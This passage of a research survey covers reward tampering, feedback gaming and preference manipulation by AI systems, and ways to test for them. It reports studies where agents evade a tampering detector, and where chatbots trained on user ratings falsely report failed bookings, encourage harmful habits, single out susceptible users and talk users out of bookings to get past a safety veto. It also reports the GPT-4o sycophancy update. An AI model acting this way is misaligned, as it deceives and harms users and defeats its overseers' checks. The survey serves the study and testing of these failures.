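The guarantee also depends on how tampering changes the ratings. Suppose that tampering sets every rating to 10 instead of adding 10. Ratings of working then average 5.5 and ratings of tampering average 5, so the agent still learns to prefer working, but more slowly the more often it tampers. If tampering instead makes the user approve of tampering and leaves the other ratings unchanged, working averages 1 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to prefer tampering. An assistant that persuades its user that flattery is helpful has corrupted the feedback in this way. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption.

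Decoupled feedback also takes extra work to collect, because users nearly always react to the answer they have just seen. The designer has to ask somebody about an answer the assistant could have given but didn't. Having a supervisor rate each action before the agent carries it out could give similar protection, as Uesato and colleagues note, but then the agent has to wait for the supervisor at every step.

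### The experiments in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world built for studying tampering. The agent receives feedback through registers. Each register is a pair of blocks, and the agent reads the distance between them as the register's value. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one block changes the reading at the next step, and moving the other also changes every later reading.

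In the main task, small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10, and collecting that apple ends the episode. The best strategy is therefore to gather the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They trained agents with the policy-gradient method described above and with a version of Q-learning.

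| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of its own action, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of its own action, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward, beyond the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

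The agent in the last row is the baseline. It gained nothing from the registers but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so a rate near 6% doesn't indicate an incentive to disturb them. The decoupled policy gradient agent matched this rate. The decoupled Q-learning agent's rate was somewhat higher, and it rose to 19% without a correction for how often the agent asks about each action.

Detecting and punishing tampering, the obvious alternative, can teach an agent to evade the detector. On an ordinary agent that hadn't trained against it, the detector ended 98% of all episodes and missed none of those with tampering. An agent trained against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The decoupled agents did much better, even though the user's approval in these experiments didn't take tampering into account.

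This is good evidence that decoupling works when its assumptions hold, but the experiment favoured those assumptions. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so it took into account the long-term consequences of every action. Moving a block shifts a reading in roughly the same way whatever the query was about. Training took around 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Most results are averages over only two training runs, though these differed little.

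### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted overseers

Most of the drop in tampering occurred even without decoupling. Agents that received approval for their own actions tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, compared with 78% for ordinary reinforcement learning. These agents are myopic, meaning that training credits each action only with the approval it receives at that step. They threw or carried a register when one lay on their way to the apples, but didn't seek one out.

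Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) base a method on this in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent looks only one step ahead, and an overseer (a person or another system) judges whether each step is good in the long run. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which one action sets up an undeserved reward and a later one collects it.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program, and its final reward is the share of tests the program passes. The figures here are invented.

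| Tests | Later reward for the program | Overseer's rating of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training credits the first step with the later reward, so the agent learns to write weak tests that make the next step easier. The agent learns to write thorough tests under myopic training, which credits the first step only with the overseer's rating. This works even if the overseer doesn't realize that weak tests would make the next step easier, as long as the overseer doesn't prefer them.

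A drawback of myopic training is that the agent can't discover a good plan that the overseer fails to recognize. If an odd-looking first step, such as deleting much of the old program, would lead to a much better result, an agent trained in the ordinary way could learn this by trial and error. A myopic agent will learn to avoid the step if the overseer rates it poorly. It can still carry out each step better than the overseer, but its long-term planning depends on the overseer's foresight.

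Myopic training also doesn't prevent single-step tricks. If one flattering message is enough to raise the overseer's rating, the agent has an immediate reason to send it. Whether the method is enough therefore depends on how much the agent can do within what the designer counts as a step. If a step is one line of code, the agent can do little to influence anyone, but if it is a whole afternoon of unsupervised work, the agent can prepare a trick in the morning's files and collect the reward before the overseer looks. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, which they warn against generalizing.

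The timing of the rating also matters, because an overseer who rates the first step by its outcome brings the later reward back in, and the agent again gains by arranging a result that looks good. Rating before the outcome avoids this, but it conflicts with the advice to collect ratings in hindsight, which protects against users who believe false claims. A designer has to decide which danger is greater. Hindsight is safer for a shopping assistant that can't alter the television a customer receives, but a rating before the outcome is probably better for an agent that keeps working on the files the overseer will inspect.

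Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, a test-driven programming environment and a loan application environment. They conclude that it can mitigate multi-step reward hacking, but do not claim a guarantee. The comparison in REALab supports this conclusion, but there too the overseer's foresight came from a network that had learned from the true reward. The method's usefulness depends more on how well real people can supply such foresight than on anything tests with a simulated overseer can show.

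### Choosing and combining designs

The designs change different parts of the system, so a designer can use several at once. Uesato and colleagues' agents, for instance, are both decoupled and myopic. Everitt and colleagues suggest running an agent that plans with its current estimate alongside a direct learner and a counterfactual agent, and letting them vote on each other's plans or veto them. A veto would help most where the agents' weaknesses differ. For example, a direct learner with a sound likelihood might veto the unstoppable diamond process, while the agent that plans with its current estimate would not.

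| Design | Incentive it removes | Main assumption | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate, ignoring future changes | Steering future feedback | Good feedback arrives without the agent's help, and the estimate already penalizes loss of user control | The agent doesn't seek feedback or keep correction possible | Argument from causal diagrams and a small worked example |
| Counterfactual feedback | Steering the estimate, though not seeking information | The safe policy would draw honest and relevant feedback, and the agent can predict it | Heavy computation, and little guidance on tasks beyond the safe policy | Mathematical argument and a twelve-square board |
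| Decoupled approval | Tampering that raises all ratings equally | Corruption doesn't depend on the query, and the user can judge long-term effects | Extra ratings and noisier training | Proof, and 6% to 12% tampering in REALab against 78% for ordinary training |
| Myopic optimization with far-sighted approval | Preparing a trick in one step and profiting in a later one | The overseer can judge a step before its outcome is known | The agent misses good plans that the overseer doesn't recognize | Experiments in three kinds of environment, and 18% to 26% tampering in REALab without decoupling |

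## When the agent can change what the user wants

All these designs protect evidence about a single intended reward, which they assume stays the same while the agent works. But people's preferences change, and the agent may be the cause. A video service can accustom a user to thirty-second clips, and a good teacher can get a pupil to enjoy algebra. The user's later reactions are sincere, and a learner with the right likelihood interprets them correctly, but the agent has partly caused them.

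Suppose a video service shows a user two items, one after the other. At first the user likes documentaries, but the service has few good ones, so a documentary is worth only 3 to this user and a clip is worth −2 (all numbers here are invented). Watching one clip permanently makes the user prefer clips. A clip is then worth 10, because the service has so many that it can always find a suitable one, and a documentary is worth 0.

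| Items shown | Score by the user's preferences at the start | Score by the preferences at the time of each item | Score by the preferences at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary, documentary | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Documentary, clip | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Clip, documentary | 1 | −2 | 10 |
| Clip, clip | −4 | 8 | 20 |

Showing two clips is the best plan when judged by the user's final preferences and the worst when judged by their initial ones. It is also the best plan if the service scores each item by the user's preferences at the time, because the second clip gains more than the first one loses.

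The user's praise for the second clip accurately reflects what the user now wants, so this isn't feedback tampering. The earlier safeguards don't prevent the service from changing what the user wants. A direct learner can't expect to shift its belief about a fixed Θ*, but here the service determines what the user will want next. Decoupled feedback doesn't help either, because a user who has come to like clips will rate them highly whatever the service has just shown.

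### A model with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this situation as a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. The user's reward parameters now change along with the state:

T(Sₜ₊₁, Θ*ₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Θ*ₜ, Aₜ)

Θ*ₜ describes what the user wants at time t. In the paper it covers anything that affects the user's judgment, including beliefs and moods, because current reward-learning methods can't reliably separate these from preferences.

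Any reward function the user could come to have can score any step, including steps the user went through with different preferences. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under all of these reward functions. The video example is ambiguous because the best plan is two documentaries for the documentary fan and two clips for the clip fan. Including the user's preferences in the state doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the designer still has to choose which reward function scores each step.

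In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob normally values being left alone at 10 per step and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to normal.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such an agent.

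| Objective | Reward function that scores each step | What it permits or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Current (real-time) reward | The user's at that step | Permits influence whose later gains exceed its first cost |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Permits any influence the user approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Forbids adapting to later changes of mind |
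| Natural shifts reward | The one the user would have had by then without the system | Gives no credit for helping preferences develop further |
| Constrained current reward | The user's at that step | Forbids any policy that alters how preferences develop |
| Myopic reward | The user's at that step, ignoring later steps | Forbids long plans but permits influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Permits whatever that choice favours |
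| ParetoUD | All that the user could come to have | Forbids plans that any of them ranks below doing nothing |

If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns a reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to get clicks have roughly this objective. Adding these rewards assumes that a point for the ordinary Bob is equal to a point for Bob the conspiracy theorist, and nobody knows how to check that.

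Judged by Bob's final preferences, even a single step of influence scores 100, compared with 10 without influence. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF most closely matches this objective because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Scoring the agent by Bob's initial reward protects the ordinary Bob. But if the designers learn his reward when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the agent will keep him that way and pull him back if he recovers. Retraining may not help, since Bob will say he likes things as they are. An agent that scores by initial preferences can also have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. The agent pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he gets −10 per step under the preferences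 he then has.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon removes some of these incentives. In the video example, an agent that plans only one item ahead and uses the user's current preferences shows a documentary, for a reward of 3 instead of −2. If it plans two items ahead, it shows clips. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for users who have two possible reward functions and can switch from one to the other but not back. If the switch raises the long-run average reward per step, an agent that maximizes current reward will cause it once its horizon is long enough. But a short horizon can also make an agent ignore delayed harm. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so only an agent that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

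ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy must do at least as well as inaction under every reward function the user could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that no other passing policy can beat under one reward function without doing worse under another. Suppose that showing nothing is worth 0 to both versions of the video user. Showing two clips fails because the documentary fan loses 4. Showing one documentary and one clip passes because the documentary fan gets 1 and the clip fan gets 10, so the rule can allow influence that permanently changes the user.

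However, it allows only inaction for Bob and Derek. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this would often be the result in practice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

### Measuring shifts in recommender systems

A company can also try to find out how its system would change people before it deploys it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose the following procedure:

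1. Collect logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose.
2. Train a network to predict each user's next preferences. The logs don't contain preferences, so the designer assumes a version of the Boltzmann model and adjusts the network until its predicted preferences explain the next choice.
3. Let the new recommender interact with users simulated by this network, and record how their preferences move.
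4. Compare the result with "safe" shifts. One reference point is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that shows random items, which the paper calls natural preference shifts.

The researchers penalize unwanted preference shifts by training the recommender on the sum of three scores, one each for the value of the user's chosen items under their current, initial and natural preferences.

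They tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The table shows average total scores for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users.

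| Score by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users to one part of the circle, where they chose items they would previously have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it without pressure.

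A real company would have to train on the learned network instead of on its users. Here, training on the network worked almost as well, and the penalty raised the true sum of the three scores from 3.36 to 15.52. The network ranked the two recommenders correctly but understated the difference between them by about a third. It estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, so a company that evaluated only its existing recommender might have underestimated the problem.

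The penalized recommender did well on the same scores it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that users would be better off. Random items also influence people, so calling that reference point "natural" isn't quite accurate. The researchers also chose a setting that rewarded manipulation.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), one of several later papers on how recommenders change people, notes that studies of real users are limited by platform policies and short observation periods, while simulation results depend on the simulation's assumptions. *SimUSER* (2025) used language models to play 50 users of a film service that recommended only action and horror. The simulated users came to rate these genres higher, mainly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This agrees with the theory, but the language models may simply have learned from their training text that people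 behave this way. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) objects to simulated users in general, because they lack the changing emotions and real stakes that make people easier or harder to influence.

Kanwal and Tran cite two large experiments on real people. In one, changing the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users shifted the emotions those users expressed. In the other, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. Both are good evidence that platforms affect what people feel and think. Neither tested a recommender with a penalty for preference shifts, so they don't show whether the 2022 method would work outside a simulation.

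### Teaching and manipulation

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who would condemn the system that converts Bob would approve of the trainer. If they are right about both cases, an objective that uses only these numbers must be wrong about one of them, because it has to treat Bob and Diana alike.

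People who want strict limits on influence can point to the information personalized systems have about their users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system could gradually move people towards commercially or politically valuable preferences, and calls this preference laundering. The company could then use the user's wishes to justify supplying what it already wanted to supply.

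Kanwal and Tran reply that no system can avoid influencing preferences, because people form them by acting and being asked. Patients favour a treatment more when a doctor gives its survival rate instead of its death rate, although both describe the same odds. Even a request for feedback can therefore shape the preference it is meant to measure. Much of the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot is also to change the user. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that an AI system can err by causing illegitimate changes in values or by preventing legitimate ones.

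Kanwal and Tran are right that a complete ban is unworkable, but that doesn't make any particular influence acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, proposes judging influence by whose interests it serves, with the user's own goals as a standard. This works well while those goals stay the same, but if the robot has changed them, someone has to decide whether to use the old goals or the new ones.

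Carroll and colleagues concede that Bob's and Diana's cases look alike partly because the model leaves out a lot, including how the change happened and what each person thinks about being changed. The main proposals for judging influence are meant to supply this information.

### Consent

Diana's and Bob's cases differ in consent if she signed up for the nudges when she was rested and he never asked for conspiracy theories. The designer has to ask before the influence starts, because the influence may shape any later answer. The user also needs to know the direction of the change. Users can't learn from "We personalize your feed" that they may lose interest in long films. Estimates like those in the 2022 paper could help, since a company has to predict a shift before it can ask permission for it.

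*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) recommends that organizations tell users when a system's output is meant to influence their decisions, remind them at set intervals that they are dealing with AI, and collect complaints about manipulation.

Consent is hard to apply when the user's requests conflict over time. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that rule and order fast food. The designer has to decide in advance which request the assistant should follow. For example, the assistant could let Alice cancel the rule with a day's notice, which would protect her from a passing craving without binding her forever.

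### Reflection

Under a standard of reflection, influence is acceptable if the user still endorses it after thinking it over. Kanwal and Tran's version uses the user's final preferences to evaluate the whole interaction and limits how dissatisfied the user may be with it. On its own, this limit has the same weakness as the final reward objective, since Bob the conspiracy theorist is delighted with what happened to him.

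They therefore combine it with other constraints. One is that the system must not increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would protect Bob if the theories are false, and it would not restrict Diana's trainer. It wouldn't protect the video user, who believes nothing false about documentaries.

In practice, the designer has to interview users long after the system has influenced them, and preferably after a break from using it. The designer should tell them what they were like before, including what they said at the time, and what the system did. Even then, the system has helped shape the person answering, so the interview is better at finding regret than at proving that a change was good.

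### A baseline of no influence

One approach compares the user's preferences with a baseline instead of relying on the user's verdict. Kanwal and Tran limit how far the user's expected preferences under the system may move from those under a reference policy, both at each step and in total. The designer chooses the limits and the reference policy, and the choice of reference policy matters a great deal.

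In an invented example, a pupil's interest in mathematics is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a year it would still be 0.2 without a tutor, 0.5 with a human tutor and 0.55 with an AI tutor. If the pupil's interest may differ from the baseline by at most 0.1, the AI tutor exceeds the limit when the baseline is no tuition but stays within it when the baseline is a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran suggest the human tutor as a baseline for education. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention suits manipulation but not addiction or discrimination, where leaving people's preferences as they are may do more harm than changing them.

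To measure the difference, a company needs a randomly chosen group that uses the reference system, or no system, long enough for the effects to appear. It should compare the full distribution of preferences in each group. Kanwal and Tran's formula compares averages, so a news feed that pushed half its readers to the left and half to the right could go undetected. The 2024 definition of influence used by Carroll and colleagues would detect this shift, because it compares the full distribution of how preferences develop.

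Few products justify this much work. Kanwal and Tran propose scaling the requirements with a system's influence. A spelling checker can do without a control group, but a companion chatbot that someone talks to every evening for years probably needs one.

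## Testing systems trained on user reactions

The diagrams and calculations in earlier sections can show that an agent would gain by influencing its users, but not whether ordinary training will teach it to. Researchers have tested this by training language models on simulated users. Companies have also trained chatbots on real users' reactions and have publicly described the side effects.

### Training on simulated ratings

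In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. They built four environments in which they expected user ratings to reward bad behaviour.

| Environment | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a harmful habit and badly wants to continue it | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
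| Booking | The user wants a ticket or a table, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Report a successful booking, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

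Each round of training went like this:

1. The model talked to simulated users for one or two turns. Another language model had written the opening situations, about 128,000 in all, so the model in training never saw the same one twice.
2. A language model playing the user rated each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and left out the rest.
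4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made the answers in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. KTO doesn't need two answers to the same question, which thumbs data rarely contain.
5. The updated model began the next round. Training ended when the ratings stopped rising.

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme, even though KTO can only build on answers that the model happens to produce. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters. Some of the behaviour also carried over between environments. For example, the model trained on advice consistently lied about bookings.

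Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to the user. Under the broader definition in the first section, the false booking reports also count as feedback tampering.

### Two users in a hundred

Probably not everyone with a harmful habit would reward a therapist for encouraging it, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. The smaller, susceptible group rewarded encouragement, while the larger group gave better ratings to honest advice. The model could read notes on each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

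When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model still encouraged their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

For example, suppose susceptible users rate a harmful answer 9 and a good answer 4, while other users rate the harmful answer 2 and the good answer 8.

| What the model does | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the good answer | 7.92 |
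| Gives everyone the harmful answer | 2.14 |
| Gives only susceptible users the harmful answer | 8.02 |

A model that can't tell the two groups apart gets the highest ratings by behaving well. With these ratings, a harmful answer raises the model's expected rating only if the user is at least 55% likely to be susceptible, given the information the model has. The notes can make it that likely, and the model then gets higher ratings by treating the two groups differently, however small the susceptible group is.

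The notes don't have to mention gullibility. Williams and colleagues tried other clues, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users:

- When the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the first group faster than it had with the original notes. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.
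- When the notes were gone and the user's message contained only faint hints, the model had difficulty with one-turn conversations but none with two-turn ones.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to tell them apart from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with the others.

The last result shows that targeting can also hurt people who would never have rewarded the behaviour. The result with colours is a bigger problem for testers, because it means they can't rely on a list of plausible vulnerabilities.

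Paid raters are somewhat better protected than users. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Benchmarks and vetoes

The researchers next checked whether standard tests would have caught the problem. Two of the tests measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. One measures whether the model changes a quiz answer when the user suggests a different one, and the other measures whether it praises an argument or poem more when the user likes it. The third measures how often the model completes a sentence in a toxic way.

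Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of the training users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. This makes sense because the test questions don't come from anyone the model has learned to target.

Adding conventional safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it. In the therapy environment, they improved the benchmark scores without reducing the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer.

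The other safeguard was a veto, in which a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the conversations before each round of training and removed those it classified as harmful. Williams and colleagues tried versions based on a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. The veto often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

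In the booking environment, the veto largely stopped the model from claiming false successes. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, so that they had no failed booking to complain about. The researchers had told the second model that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deception, but it still missed many of these conversations. As with the tampering detector in REALab, training against an imperfect check favoured behaviour that the check didn't detect.

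The veto failed differently in the therapy and politics environments. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The model's reasoning wasn't a reliable warning sign either. When the researchers let a trained therapy model write out its thoughts before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It sometimes wrote openly about manipulating the user for the user's own good, but a reviewer looking only for hostile intentions would have found very few.

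### What simulated users can establish

These experiments show that when some users reward harmful answers, a common training method can turn a well-behaved model into a harmful one. The method can also confine the harm to a small group, and standard tests can miss this. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers, so the experiments can't show how many real users do.

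Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and people who took the harmful action in the advice environment had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The researchers reply that a small minority of real users with similar reactions would be enough for the problem to arise.

That reply is mostly convincing, but it doesn't account for how little feedback real users give. The simulated users rated every answer, and each rating averaged the rating model's predicted scores, which removed much of the noise. If real users react to only one answer in a thousand, and a susceptible 2% of users receive 20,000 of a million answers, the system gets about 20 reactions from that group. Learning to target the group from so few would be difficult. A billion answers would produce about 20,000 reactions from the group, so the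 danger is greater for the largest services than for a small company with the same training method.

The researchers didn't try the experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Evidence about real users comes from milder cases.

### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can put a heart on a message they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts for training. Meta trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had a heart, to predict whether a message would receive one. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The training reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 for all three versions, but the weight on predicted hearts differed. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version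 answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had shown no sign of leaving.

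In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. A goodbye therefore predicts a heart without making the conversation any better. Meta's heart predictor, like any naive reward model, couldn't correct for this.

The helpfulness score of Han and colleagues' strongest version fell by 0.25, so their figures for that version don't support their summary of more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The score comes from a model of paid raters' choices. If the gap were the same on every prompt, such raters would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it happened while training was still pushing the score up.

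The gain in hearts for the middle version is also uncertain. A million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. Even this range assumes that prompts are independent, although one user may send many.

Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to use the chatbot the following week. This doesn't settle whether hearts measure benefit, because a lonely person may come back every day to a chatbot that does them no good.

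### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that the chatbot's memory of its users made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

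OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separates the causes. The episode is therefore good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to such a failure, but not that they caused it alone. In an earlier statement, quoted on OpenAI's user forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

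Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model.

The trial with users couldn't have settled the matter, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Training a model on thumbs ratings should improve its ratings whether or not its answers get better. OpenAI has since said it will block a release for poor behaviour even when such trials have good results.

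### How people rate flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that directly measured users' preference for agreement. In the first, 804 people read a dilemma and were asked to imagine being the person who described it, whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then saw an AI answer that sided with either the person or the forum. In the second, another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

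In both experiments, people rated the quality of the agreeable model's answers 9% higher, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the live conversations, people who talked to the agreeable model became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the other model.

The live experiment compared approval with condemnation, so it doesn't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. It also didn't establish who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The first experiment doesn't have this second weakness, because the forum had given a verdict, and agreeable answers still got higher ratings.

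Participants' personality, age and experience with AI didn't significantly change how much flattery raised their ratings. This differs from the therapy simulation, where only a few users rewarded harmful answers. A preference that most people share can change how a model behaves towards everyone.

The final paper, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, adds an experiment in which some people believed a human had written the answer. This belief did not significantly change how the answer affected their judgment. The paper also reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, so users can encounter such answers without special instructions.

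*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It examines conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning roughly that they might weaken a person's hold on their own beliefs, values or decisions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average, and the pattern was similar across subjects. Most people never rate a conversation, and the comparison can't establish why users gave a thumbs-up. But a developer who trained on these ratings would reward such conversations more than ordinary ones.

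### Comparing behaviour across user types

A developer can use these findings to design tests for a trained system. The control groups and withheld data have to be ready before training starts. The first thing to check in the finished model is whether it treats different users differently.

The tester takes requests like those in the training data and makes several copies of each, which differ only in what the system knows about the user, such as stored notes or earlier messages. The tester runs each copy for several turns, and raters who don't know which user is which judge the answers. If the system warns one user about debt but helps another to gamble, and the two differ only by a line in their notes, it has probably learned to target certain users.

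Testers should start with the groups that training most rewarded the system for telling apart. They can look for users who gave thumbs-ups to answers that experts consider bad, and then search the stored notes for anything that distinguishes these users from the rest. The search should include details that seem irrelevant, like a favourite colour.

Averages over all users are not enough, because they can hide a large increase in harm to a small group. For example, a model might give harmful answers 1% of the time before training. If training raises that rate to 90% for a susceptible 2% of users and leaves it unchanged for the others, the overall rate rises only to 2.8%.

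Random samples also have to be large. A sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none from the susceptible group. If only a tenth of that group's requests give the model an opportunity to do harm, a tester needs about 1,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one such request. Constructing matched copies takes much less effort, provided the tester has guessed the right clue.

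This test can miss a clue that nobody varied, or harm that affects everyone, like the false booking reports or a general increase in flattery. Different treatment isn't always bad, since a doctor's chatbot should answer a nurse and a frightened child differently. Someone has to judge whether the answers are good, and the veto experiments suggest that a language model shouldn't do this alone.

### Comparing reactions with outcomes

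The next test compares users' reactions with what actually happened, which the tester checks through a source the agent can't influence. For a booking agent, the tester can ask the airline which tickets exist.

The most useful figure is how often users approve of failures. In an invented example, an agent's booking success rate is 50% both before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
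|---|---|---|
| Users approve of a successful booking | 90% | 90% |
| Users approve of a failed booking | 20% | 85% |
| Overall approval | 55% | 87.5% |
| Approved bookings that exist | 82% | 51% |

Before training, approval was good evidence of a ticket. Afterwards it is almost worthless, and the agent has probably learned to hide its failures.

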